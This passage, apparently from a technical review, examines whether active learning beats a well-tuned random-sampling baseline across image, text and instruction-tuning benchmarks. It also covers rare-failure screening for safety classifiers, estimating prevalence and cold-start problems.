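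Mittal and colleagues also pointed out that active learning uses its large pool of unlabelled images only to choose which ones to label, whereas semi-supervised learning also trains the network on them. The version they used trains the network to give the same prediction for an unlabelled image and a distorted copy of it. With 5,000 random labels, it almost matched the accuracy the selection rules had reached with 20,000 chosen labels, a label ratio of a little over 0.25 without any selection. Combining the two approaches helped a little on CIFAR-10, where learning loss beat random sampling by 0.7 points, but on CIFAR-100 the same combination at best matched random sampling.

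Classifying a photograph takes one click, which may leave little to save, so Mittal and colleagues tested outlining every object in a scene. They estimated this at 33 clicks per image and set the budget in clicks. The entropy rule beat random sampling by about 1.1 points on a standard measure of overlap. Learning from the unlabelled images as well raised random sampling's score by 4.1 points, to a best result that no selection rule improved on.

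Munjal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They trained five models from each of five starting sets, or 25 per method, and found no rule whose accuracy differed significantly from random sampling. They then added regularisation by distorting images at random and averaging several snapshots of the network from late in training. With regularisation, the random baseline reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20% of the labels, compared with 82.6% using 40% of the labels without it. None of the rules beat the regularised baseline.

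Regularisation also made the baseline much less sensitive to bad labels. When Munjal and colleagues scrambled a fifth of the new labels in each round, the plain random baseline ended at 70.0% and the regularised one at 85.4%. This is relevant to preference data, where annotators often disagree.

"No significant difference" does not rule out a modest saving, however. Accuracy typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, so an average over 25 models has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.5 points, or more if models with the same starting set have similar accuracy. The experiment could easily have missed a one-point lead. Random sampling gained 2.3 points between 15,000 and 20,000 labels, so a lead of that size would save about 2,100 labels out of 20,000.

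In Munjal and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, however, VAAL's lead over random sampling grew with regularisation. With 15% of the images labelled, the lead was 0.4 points without regularisation and 1.3 points with it. Interpolating on the regularised random curve gives a label ratio of about 0.87. Each of these figures comes from a single run because the training required so much computation, so they are only weak evidence that a good training recipe doesn't always remove the advantage.

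### What still beat random

Lüth and colleagues ran a broader test with tuned baselines. They argued that earlier evaluations covered too few kinds of data, too few starting budgets and too few batch sizes, used badly configured classifiers, and lacked comparisons with methods that learn from unlabelled images. They used five datasets and three ranges of label budget, and kept two of the datasets out of development to imitate a team applying a method to a new problem.

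BADGE, the rule that did best overall, picks uncertain examples whose gradients differ from one another. The table compares it with random sampling at the largest budgets, using accuracy averaged over all rounds and three runs. The pretrained networks had first learned from unlabelled images to match two distorted copies of the same image.

| Dataset | Random, standard training | BADGE's lead | Random, pretrained | BADGE's lead |
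|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 0.7 points | 89.9% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7% | 1.5 | 67.6% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven classes | 72.6% | 3.1 | 75.5% | 1.5 |
| MIO-TCD (traffic photographs) | 60.7% | 5.5 | 69.8% | 2.0 |
| ISIC-2019 (skin lesions) | 52.7% | 3.6 | 55.5% | 2.1 |

BADGE beat random sampling in every case, so a tuned baseline doesn't eliminate its advantage. Pretraining raised random sampling's score by 2.7 to 9.1 points and reduced BADGE's lead on four of the five datasets. BADGE's lead was largest on the three datasets with uneven class sizes, where random sampling finds few examples of the rare classes.

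Some of the lead on the traffic and skin images may still come from poorly tuned training settings. With standard training, accuracy on both datasets dropped at around 7,000 labels. Lüth and colleagues traced the drop to settings they had tuned on the smaller starting set, and changing the learning rate stabilised the results. Their study was designed to avoid badly configured baselines, which suggests that this is hard to do.

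Lüth and colleagues also tried semi-supervised training, which took about 80 times as long. With it, random sampling beat BADGE by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 at a medium budget, while BADGE led by 2.5 points on the version of CIFAR-10 with uneven classes. On the traffic and skin images, semi-supervised training with the starting labels was hardly better than standard training, so they didn't test active learning with it there. They object to the view that learning from unlabelled data makes active learning redundant, because semi-supervised training failed on the same realistic datasets where selection helped most.

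### A smaller lead can be a larger saving

Defenders of active learning can also say that critics should compare the labels needed to reach a given accuracy, not the accuracy reached with a given number of labels. Mittal and colleagues made the second comparison and saw the differences between methods almost vanish with augmentation. But a good training recipe also flattens the learning curve, so each point of accuracy that still separates two methods corresponds to more labels. This would explain why their result seems to conflict with an earlier one. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) reports that Beck and colleagues (2021), whose benchmark covered five image datasets, found that augmentation improved BADGE's label efficiency as well as its accuracy.

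In Lüth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the random baseline's accuracy with standard training rose from 72.4% at 1,000 labels to 90.5% at 10,000, about 5.4 points per doubling. With pretraining it rose from 86.2% to 91.4%, about 1.6 points per doubling. Combining these slopes with BADGE's average leads gives a rough estimate that BADGE needs 0.91 times as many labels as random sampling with standard training, and 0.65 times as many with pretraining. For CIFAR-100 the ratios are 0.90 and 0.87. These estimates treat the lead and the slope as constant, though neither is. Still, they suggest that a better baseline can leave the proportional saving intact or even increase it.

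Selection still saves fewer labels when the random baseline is well trained. A pretrained network reaches 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 random labels, so selection with a ratio of 0.65 would save 350 of them. Without pretraining, random sampling needs more than 5,000 labels to reach the same accuracy, so pretraining alone saves over 4,000.

Beck and colleagues' random baseline was also weaker than it could have been. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, it reached about 55% accuracy, which was the best of the earlier ResNet18 results that Lüth and colleagues collected but 17 points below their own. Other optimistic figures don't involve a random baseline. *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (Takezoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which training on 40% of the data, chosen by active learning, gave the same accuracy as training on all of it.

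### Tuning the selection method costs labels

Unlike random sampling, an active method has selection settings that can be wrong, such as the batch size, and the researcher also has to choose the selection rule. In an experiment where the labels already exist and are only hidden from the method, trying ten versions and keeping the best takes only computing time. On a new problem, each version selects different examples, and people have to label them before anyone can see which version worked.

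Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. A team can add the labels from the losing versions to its training set, but those labels may help no more than random ones, so every trial reduces the saving. The team could instead rely on whatever worked on earlier datasets, but Lüth and colleagues found cases where this would have failed. On the traffic photographs, BALD (with pretraining) and entropy (with standard training) did worse than random sampling, which the researchers say nobody could have predicted from the development datasets.

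Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, measured the risk from a single setting, the "pool ratio". Many methods score a random subset of the unlabelled pool instead of all of it, and the pool ratio is the number of examples scored for each one chosen. Ren and colleagues tested 11 methods at pool ratios from 2 to 64 on eight problems, such as predicting the drag on a yacht's hull from its shape. Each run began with 80 labels and added 40 in each of 50 rounds, and they repeated every run five times. Eight of the 11 methods did worse than random sampling on at least one problem at some pool ratio.

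A larger pool contains more informative examples, but also more near-duplicates of the most informative one. With a ratio of 2, the method picks 40 examples out of 80, so the batch has to be fairly varied. With a ratio of 64, it picks 40 out of 2,560, and an uncertainty rule may take nearly all of them from one small region. Ren and colleagues confirmed that batches chosen by uncertainty rules became less varied as the ratio rose.

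No single ratio was best on every problem, even for one method. Ren and colleagues tried giving each method the ratio that had most often won across the eight problems. This usually helped, but many methods still lost to random sampling in some cases. The test also favored the chosen ratio, because it was judged on problems that had been used to choose it.

The three methods that never did worse than random all used the distance between inputs, and one of them, coreset, used only that. This result may not hold for other kinds of data. Ren and colleagues' problems have 1 to 14 input variables, so distance is easy to interpret. Werner and colleagues found that coreset did not reliably beat random sampling on images. Language-model methods have similar settings, including how many prompts to score and how many responses to generate for each, and the best values may depend just as much on the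 data.

### What remains on top of the best recipe

Werner and colleagues asked how much choosing which examples to label adds once every easier improvement is in place. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of 60,000 photographs of six kinds of scene. They added 500 labels per round up to labeling budgets of 10,000 to 30,000, repeated each experiment 20 times, and measured accuracy averaged over all rounds.

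With plain training, the best selection rules raised this average by 1 to 4% relative to random sampling. Augmentation and pretraining raised it by up to 60% with randomly chosen examples. These are relative changes, so if random sampling averaged 50% accuracy, a 4% lift would take it to 52%. Selection also took more computing time because active learning retrains the network in every round, which meant 20 to 60 times here. A team using random sampling can label everything first and train once.

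Werner and colleagues then found the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each dataset and ran the selection rules on top of it. Margin sampling, BADGE and a graph-based rule called Galaxy still beat random sampling on all three datasets by a statistically significant amount, and none of the three rules was meaningfully better than the others. With 20 repeats, this is better evidence that the gain survives than the earlier studies offer. Werner and colleagues show the size of the gain only in plots, and they describe active learning as a way to get the last few percentage points out of a dataset.

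Their training recipe may not have been the best possible, because they kept the optimiser's default settings and used no weight decay. They did this partly because of the validation paradox, and partly because they think tuning favours uncertainty rules over those based on diversity. Some of the remaining lead could therefore come from compensating for a fault in training. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because Lüth and colleagues tuned these settings and BADGE still led by one to two points with pretrained networks.

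In their survey, Gonsior and colleagues tested whether a rule's advantage lasts across many experimental conditions. Their 4.6 million combinations covered 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection strategies (including random sampling), six batch sizes, three types of small model and 100 starting points. Only margin-based rules ranked above random sampling overall. On most datasets, the methods differed by less than 1%.

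Gonsior and colleagues gave a score of zero to any combination that ran too slowly or crashed. This made complicated rules look worse than they were, because simple rules seldom do either. They also found that software details could matter more than the rule. Results from two versions of one rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only about 0.45. The advantage of margin sampling over entropy can't carry over to preference pairs, where the two rules are equivalent.

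Gonsior and colleagues then checked how many combinations a study needs for a stable ranking. Random subsets of fewer than 2,000 often ranked the methods very differently from the full set, and close agreement required about 4,000. They estimate that seven of the 17 earlier surveys they list covered fewer than 4,000. Many contradictory claims about which method beats random may therefore come from testing too few combinations. However, their survey didn't vary augmentation or pretraining, and it used simple classifiers on datasets of at most 20,000 examples. It shows that an average advantage over random is rare and small for such models, but this may not be true of language models.

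### A well-trained baseline for a language model

A language model is already pretrained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, which gives it one of the large gains that need no extra labels. Among the image studies, those with pretrained networks are therefore the closest comparison. But a weak training recipe could still make selection look much better than it is.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example answers, should come before any preference training. Without it, many responses may ramble or ignore the request, and preference labels go towards teaching basic habits. A rule that favours pairs with one sensible answer and one useless answer could then easily beat random sampling, although example answers might teach the same thing more cheaply. For DPO, the fine-tuned model also serves as the reference model π_ref, so a poor one affects every update. People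 often write the example answers, which makes this step costlier than flipping photographs, but the selection rule and random sampling can both start from the same fine-tuned model.

The random baseline also needs a well-chosen learning rate, regularisation strength, number of passes through the data and, for DPO, penalty coefficient β. A large model can memorise a few thousand preference pairs, and settings copied from a run with 60,000 pairs may be wrong for 2,000. If researchers tuned these settings while developing a selection rule, they should tune them as much for the random baseline, using randomly chosen pairs.

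If an active method asks people to compare new responses from its current model while the random baseline uses stored pairs from another model, any difference in results could come from the on-policy data rather than from selection. A proper random baseline draws prompts at random, generates responses with its own current model in every round, and picks two of them at random. The two methods can't share exactly the same pool of responses, because their models diverge during training, but they can share the prompts and the procedure for generating responses.

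Finally, both methods need the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Suppose a researcher reports the best of ten checkpoints for the active method and the last checkpoint for random sampling. On a test of 1,000 preference pairs, where the standard error is about 1.45 points, the best score would be about 2.2 points too high on average if the ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent. If accuracy rises 1.1 points each time the number of labels doubles, that error would look like a fourfold saving in labels. The real excess would be smaller, because the checkpoints resemble each other and are tested on the same pairs.

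## Why does a method win on one dataset and lose on another?

A well-trained baseline shows whether a selection rule beat random sampling in one experiment, but a team starting a new labelling project needs to know whether the rule will do the same on its own unlabelled data. Published results are a poor guide, because a rule can beat random sampling on one dataset and lose on another that looks much the same. Researchers have found some of the causes. One that matters a great deal for oversight is that selection helps most when the team is looking for something rare.

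### Similar datasets, opposite results

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested three selection rules on four collections of short texts: entropy, BALD and disagreement within a committee of ten models. They used a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that predates deep learning) and two small neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Each run began with labels for a random 2.5% of the pool. They compared the rules' accuracy with that of random sampling when 10% and 20% of the pool had been labeled, averaging over ten runs.

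When one model both chose the examples and learned from them, active selection won 39 of 64 comparisons, or 61%. The wins were spread very unevenly:

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Wins for active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Objective or subjective statement | 10,000 | 16 of 16 |
| Customer reviews | Positive or negative | 3,775 | 10 of 16 |
| TREC | Subject of a question (six options) | 5,952 | 7 of 16 |
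| Movie reviews | Positive or negative | 10,662 | 6 of 16 |

The first and last datasets each have about 10,000 texts, split evenly between two classes, so their size and class balance don't indicate that active learning would suit one and not the other. Many of the gaps are smaller than a point, and comparisons on the same dataset share random baselines, so the exact counts of wins and losses don't mean much. But winning every comparison on one dataset and losing more often than winning on another is hard to attribute to noise.

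Lowell and colleagues also found that at least one rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, so a researcher who tries several rules can usually report a winner. The team's first results differed a lot from those of an earlier study with a similar set-up, and they traced much of the difference to a small technical choice, namely which pretrained word vectors the networks started from.

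Active selection did better at marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. It beat random sampling by 0.3 to 1.7 points in every comparison where the same model chose the examples and was trained on them. One plausible reason is that most words aren't names, so a random sentence may contain little for the model to learn from.

### When another model inherits the labels

Human judgements are expensive, so labs often keep a labelled dataset after replacing the model that helped select it. Lowell and colleagues simulated this by training each model on examples that a different model had selected. On the four text-classification datasets, these examples beat randomly selected ones in only 37.5% of comparisons.

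The LSTM's results on movie reviews, with 20% of the pool labelled, are typical. It scored 67.2% when trained on random data, 67.0% on data it had selected itself, 65.8% on data selected by the CNN and 65.1% on data selected by the SVM. In the worst case, a CNN trained on customer reviews selected by a committee of LSTMs scored 65.2%, against 74.1% with random reviews. Since 64% of the reviews belong to the larger class, always guessing that class would have scored almost as well.

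A likely explanation is that examples near one model's decision boundary may be far from another's. The second model then gets an unrepresentative sample without the examples near its own boundary that were supposed to make up for it. Inherited data usually helped with marking names, so the harm isn't inevitable.

These models are old and very different from one another. Successive language models share much of their pretraining and may have high uncertainty on many of the same examples, so the loss could be smaller for them. But developers may well use one preference dataset for several generations of models, and a saving measured on the first could shrink or reverse on the next.

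### Different winners for images, text and tables

*A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 methods on ten image datasets with the same network. On standard image datasets, the uncertainty rules generally scored 1 to 3% above random sampling in accuracy averaged over the label budget, and none was significantly better than the others. But on TinyImageNet, which has many classes, entropy, one of the uncertainty rules, averaged 23.4% accuracy, while random sampling averaged 25.8%. Averaging the network's predictions over several passes, with random parts switched off each time, raised entropy's result to 26.3%. This suggests the rule failed because a network that is wrong three times out of four gives poor estimates of its own uncertainty.

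Learning loss, which trains an extra module to predict the network's errors, had the most erratic results. It averaged 87.4% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 81.1% for random sampling, but 56.4% on a large set of handwritten characters, where random sampling averaged 80.6%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the characters fall into too many categories for the module to predict errors well. Learning loss also did worse than random sampling on the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, but starting from a pretrained network raised its average there from 89.1% to 99.2%.

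Even its win on house numbers may not be due to selection. The network ended at 94.5% accuracy, while ordinary training on the whole dataset gave 91.9%. Training on a chosen subset wouldn't normally beat training on every label by that much, so the extra module probably improved the training itself, and the random baseline didn't have one.

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* extends the comparison to text and tables of measurements, with 50 runs of each experiment. The table gives average ranks for a few of its rules, where 1 is best and 13 is worst. An "oracle" that could check which example would most improve test accuracy always ranked first.

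| Rule | Splice (gene sequences) | DNA (gene sequences) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | News (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 4.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Least confidence | 9.6 | 11.1 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Margin | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Galaxy | 9.5 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Random | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

BALD was the best real method on Splice and came last on CIFAR-10, behind random sampling. Least confidence did almost the opposite. Margin sampling had the best average over seven datasets, at 4.8, with Galaxy at 4.9 and BADGE at 5.1. The paper names margin sampling as the best rule for text, although Galaxy ranked higher on both text datasets.

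The benchmark's designers chose its tabular datasets partly because most active methods clearly beat random sampling on them, so the benchmark can't show how often active learning works.

Some contradictions between papers are noise. The benchmark's designers ran margin sampling 100 times on Splice, then drew smaller sets from those runs, treating each set as a separate study. In some sets of three or five runs, margin sampling scored below random, although it scored higher on average over all 100. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so three runs leave about four times as much noise as 50. Zhan and colleagues used three runs, so their gaps of a point or two are uncertain, but a loss of 24 points on handwritten characters is too large to be noise.

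### Duplicates and noisy labels

Some of these reversals are due to the contents of the pool. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 requests to a chatbot are variations on 100 common questions, and the other 1,000 are all different. A random sample of 500 contains about 450 common requests and 50 unusual ones. A rule that covers each common question once has 400 labels left for unusual requests, eight times as many as random sampling gives them. An uncertainty rule that doesn't check for similarity may do worse than random sampling on the same pool.

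Redundancy gives selection little advantage over random sampling when every question has about the same number of copies, because a random sample already covers the questions well. On a dataset of chest X-rays, Zhan and colleagues got 90.8% accuracy from a random part of the data and 90.4% from all of it. Much of the data was apparently unnecessary, but random sampling avoided the waste just as well as a selection rule could have.

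Noisy labels particularly hurt uncertainty rules. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* includes an artificial dataset called Honeypot, which has two clearly separate groups of points and a patch of unreliable ones between them. A model trained on the clean groups will probably put its boundary through the patch. Uncertainty rules then keep selecting points there, and the labels teach the model little or mislead it. Entropy, margin, least confidence and BALD all did badly on Honeypot, and BADGE did worse than it had on real data.

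A second artificial dataset, Diverging Sine, gives the opposite result. Its two classes lie along wavy lines that start together and move apart. A model needs many labels where the lines are close and very few where they are far apart. Diversity rules spread their labels along the whole length and waste most of them, so coreset fell behind the uncertainty rules. Whether uncertainty or diversity is the better guide depends on where the difficult examples are and whether their labels are reliable, and a team seldom knows either before it starts.

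### Questions a model can't learn to answer

A model can stay uncertain about some examples even though their labels are correct. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about pictures. It tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods generally matched random sampling or did worse. The experiments started with between 5% and 50% of the pool labeled, so a shortage of early labels can't be the whole explanation.

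A modest saving could have gone unnoticed. On one dataset, doubling the labels from 200,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2 points. On a curve that flat, a half-point lead would be hard to see in a plot but would save about 16% of the labels.

To find out why the methods failed, they trained a model on the entire pool and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer on every pass through the data. For 25 to 30% of the examples, that probability stayed low throughout training. They checked a random sample of these examples, and all of them belonged to recognisable groups. Some questions required reading words in the picture or knowing something the picture didn't show. Others required several steps of reasoning or were ambiguous, such as asking what was on a shelf that held several things.

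Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Uncertainty rules select them because the model's predictions for them are always uncertain, and coreset selects them because they differ from the examples already labeled. The model doesn't learn from their labels, so the rules keep selecting them. Many of these questions have a clear answer, so the uncertainty isn't aleatoric. It also isn't epistemic in the useful sense, because more labels don't reduce it for a model that can't read.

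When they removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, active methods became up to two or three times as label-efficient as random sampling (a label ratio of about 0.33 to 0.5). Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool had less effect. These results are good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but a labelling team couldn't copy the method, because identifying the outliers required every label in the pool.

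Which examples are outliers also depends on the model. A newer model that can read text in pictures would learn from many of the questions that these models couldn't learn from. Reward models may have a similar problem. If one of two technical answers contains a subtle error that the reward model can't detect, the model could stay unsure which answer is better, however many such pairs people judge.

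### Looking for rare failures

Selection helps most clearly when the important examples are rare. Moderate class imbalance increases its advantage over random sampling only a little. Zhan and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest, and margin sampling's lead over random sampling grew from 1.9 to 2.6 points. But oversight often involves failures that occur once in a hundred cases, or far less often.

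Suppose 1% of a model's responses break a safety rule. If people check 1,000 random responses, they find about 10 violations, which is very few examples for training a classifier. If they already have a rough screening model, and 20% of the responses it flags are real violations, checking 1,000 flagged responses yields about 200. Finding 200 by random sampling would take about 20,000 labels.

Prevalence limits how large this advantage can be. A perfect screen can at most double the number of positives per label if half of the examples are positive, but it can raise that number up to 10,000-fold if only one in 10,000 is. Ordinary preference labels have no rare class, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and each position wins about half the time. However, certain kinds of requests or responses can be rare in preference data, such as responses that give dangerous instructions.

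OpenAI measured the effect on real traffic while building a classifier for harmful text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, combined three ways of choosing messages to label: at random, those the current classifier scored above a threshold, and those it scored close to 0.5. Starting with 6,000 labelled public examples, they ran three rounds with this mixture and three with random sampling alone. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 messages and the team added labels for about 2,000.

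| Category | Share of random sample | Share of active sample | Positives in 6,000 labels, random | Positives in 6,000 labels, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 204 | about 2,400 |

The last two columns are calculated from the shares. In each of the eight categories, the active sample had 10 to 22 times as many positives as the random sample. The random sample had only two examples of hateful threats, so a classifier trained on it could hardly learn that category.

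Finding more positives per label doesn't save labels in the same proportion, because the aim is a good classifier, and the hundredth example of self-harm improves it less than the fifth. Markov and colleagues show that active selection improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category, and mention gains of up to tenfold for rare ones. Their measure combines the share of positives the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A tenfold gain is therefore possible only from a score of 0.1 or less, and it is weak evidence of how many random labels would have achieved the same result. They also ran each strategy only once, which is enough to establish a 20-fold difference in positives but not to measure the gain in performance precisely.

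In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Google system for detecting adverts that are offensive only when paired with a particular search. An advert for a revealing dress may be acceptable in general but not for someone searching for children's clothes. They began with adverts that people had labelled offensive and linked each one to others with similar images or landing pages. They then spread the "offensive" label along these links and used the adverts it reached to find borderline cases for people to judge. In a live test, the finished system showed over 80% fewer offensive combinations than the old one, at the same false-alarm rate.

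The search for borderline cases may have contributed a lot to this result or very little. The old system was a small classifier trained only on human labels. The new one had a better design and learned from billions of labels produced by a large Gemini model, and another Gemini model scored the live test. Kumar and colleagues don't report a version that kept everything else and chose the human-labelled examples at random. (Google's separate claim of a 10,000-fold reduction in training data also concerns advertising.)

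### What a screen hides

A screening model finds the failures that it can already partly detect. In the example, 10,000 of a million responses are violations. If the screen flags 20,000 responses and 20% of those are violations, it catches 4,000. The other 6,000 are among the 980,000 unflagged responses, and a team that labels only flagged responses will never see them. Retraining on the new labels may make this worse, since the screen gets better at detecting the familiar kinds of violation and learns nothing about the rest.

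Markov and colleagues found blind spots of this sort in OpenAI's classifier. It was weak on typing errors and deliberate misspellings, so a threat with digits in place of letters might get a low score and never reach an annotator. This is one reason to keep a random stream alongside the others. Markov and colleagues also had people attack each new version before release (red-teaming) to find weaknesses that the test data had missed.

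Labelling a random sample of unflagged responses can uncover violations that the screen misses, if they aren't too rare. In the example, about 0.6% of unflagged responses are violations, so 500 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a kind of violation occurs only once in 10,000 of these responses, the same chance requires about 30,000 labels. Deliberately trying to provoke such a rare violation is a more practical way to find it. The limits of random labelling are a serious problem for AI oversight, because the most worrying failures may be ones that no existing monitor recognises.

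Selection also hides how common a failure is. A team that looks only at its 1,000 flagged responses will see a violation rate of 20%, when the true rate is 1%. It can correct for this if it also samples the rest. Suppose it labels 500 random flagged responses and 500 random unflagged ones, and finds 100 violations in the first group and 3 in the second. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives

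0.02 × (100/500) + 0.98 × (3/500) = 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.0%

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.34 percentage points, compared with about 0.31 for 1,000 labels all chosen at random. The split design therefore measures prevalence almost as precisely and finds ten times as many violations. More generally, a team can weight each label by one divided by the probability that the method would choose that example. This fails for a method that always takes the highest scores, because most examples then have no chance of being chosen, and weighting can't correct for examples that are never labeled.

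### Choosing instruction data for language models

Rankings are just as unstable when researchers choose data for instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. Researchers claim that several methods can find a small subset that works at least as well as the full collection. These methods choose from examples that already have answers, so they save computation but not annotation. Many of them score the answers, so a team couldn't use them to decide which requests people should write answers for.

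*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four such methods with random selection in more than 60 configurations. None beat random selection consistently across tests. Cherry, which favours examples where the request does little to help the model predict the answer, was the best of the four when they chose 5,000 examples from a dataset called Dolly, but the worst when they chose 10,000.

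The results also depended on the test. A method called DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better. But AlpacaEval scores correlated at best weakly with scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys precise instructions. With larger subsets, the methods that did well on one test tended to do worse on the other.

Several methods didn't save computation. On Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples, running Cherry cost about $111 in rented computing and DEITA about $34, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

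These datasets are small by current standards. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose from a pool of up to 5.8 million examples and averaged the trained models' scores over seven tests. The first two columns of results show the scores when they chose 10,000 examples separately for each test, and the last column shows the scores when they chose one set of 326,000 for all seven.

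| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| IFD (the score that Cherry uses) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity worked badly in the small pool and worse in the large one. One likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.2% of the large one, and the most extreme scores in a large, messy pool tend to belong to errors and oddities.

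RDS+ improved with the larger pool. It starts with a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the tasks the model should do well. It represents each target and pool example by an average of the language model's internal activations, then selects the pool examples most similar to the target ones. A larger pool contains closer matches. Training on the 326,000 examples it chose, about 6% of the pool, gave almost the same result as training on the whole pool. Processing the pool takes so much computation that RDS+ saved computation overall only when Ivison and colleagues selected about 326,000 examples or more.

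The size of RDS+'s lead depends on which random baseline is used. RDS+ beat purely random selection, which scored 44.5, by 6.4 points, and beat balanced random selection, which draws equally from each source, by 3.4 points. Nearly half of the 6.4-point lead could therefore have come from balancing the sources, which requires no scoring. The RDS+ results come from single runs.

RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because its target examples normally resemble the test questions. Ivison and colleagues checked how much this matters by taking target examples from two sets of requests unrelated to most of the tests. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations, its score fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. With Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, it scored 50.4, which suggests that good general-purpose targets might be enough. But when they repeated the Arena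 Hard version with a newer model and a different pool, RDS+ scored 67.3, below the 74.7 for balanced random selection.

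## Why do active methods often lose when labels are fewest?

Many selection rules do worse than random sampling when labels are fewest, even though a team that can collect only 200 labels has more reason to choose them carefully than a team that can collect 50,000. Most of these rules depend on a model's predictions, and a model trained on 50 or 100 examples predicts poorly. Researchers call this early stage the cold start.

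Mittal and colleagues, whose larger experiments found little benefit from selection once models were trained well, also tested small budgets. On CIFAR-10, they started with 250 labelled images and added 250 per round, up to 2,000. On CIFAR-100, they used steps of 500, up to 4,000. No selection rule consistently beat random sampling on either dataset. Random sampling with semi-supervised learning gave the best results, and some selection rules combined with semi-supervised learning did considerably worse. Without semi-supervised learning, only disagreement within an ensemble of five networks finished ahead of random sampling, and its small lead could be noise because each method was run only two or three times.

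### What goes wrong in the first batches

One cause is that a network trained on a handful of labels per class tends to memorise them, which makes its confidence on other examples unreliable. The images with the lowest confidence may be nowhere near the real boundary between two classes.

A second cause is that the chosen batch can be badly unbalanced. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Making Your First Choice*, had several rules choose the very first batch from collections of medical images, then counted how many of the classes each batch included:

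| Rule | Tissue slides, 26 images | Blood cells, 23 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 94% |
| Coreset | 78% | 88% |
| BALD | 44% | 88% |
| Entropy | 33% | 63% |
| VAAL | 11% | 13% |

Entropy sampling selected examples from only three of the nine classes in the tissue slides, and VAAL from only one. A classifier can't learn a class that is missing from its labels. The test is harsh, because most teams draw their first batch at random and use these rules only afterwards.

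Chen and colleagues tested how much missing classes contributed to the failures by using the hidden labels to make each rule pick equally from every class. They measured AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a member of a class above a non-member. With 499 tissue slides, balancing raised margin sampling from 91.0% to 97.9%, above random sampling's 96.4%. With 899 slides, it raised entropy sampling from 87.5% to 95.2%, still below random sampling's 97.6%. With 345 organ scans, margin sampling stayed near 86% even after balancing, while random sampling scored 93.1%. Class bias therefore explains only some of the failures. Chen and colleagues also blame outliers, unusual images from which a model learns little about ordinary ones.

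Better uncertainty estimates wouldn't solve the problem either. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022, *Active Learning on a Budget*) trained a network on every label in CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a new network, which started with 10 labels and gained 10 per round. Averaged over 100 networks, choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They suggest that ordinary uncertainty sampling does better because errors in its estimates make its choices more random.

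### Why easy examples should come first

Hacohen and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the pool has two regions, each with its own learner. A share p of the examples is in the easy region, where m labels bring the error down to E(m). In the hard region, m labels do only as much good as αm labels would in the easy one. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

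p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(αm₂)

Random sampling sets m₁ = pm and m₂ = (1 − p)m. Moving a few labels from the hard region to the easy one lowers the total error if

E′(pm) / E′(α(1 − p)m) > α(1 − p)/p

where E′ is the slope of the error curve. With very few labels, both regions are near the start of the curve, so the ratio on the left is close to 1. The right side is below 1 by their definition of "easy", so extra labels should go to the easy region. As labels accumulate, the error in the easy region flattens out, the ratio falls, and the hard region becomes the better place for them.

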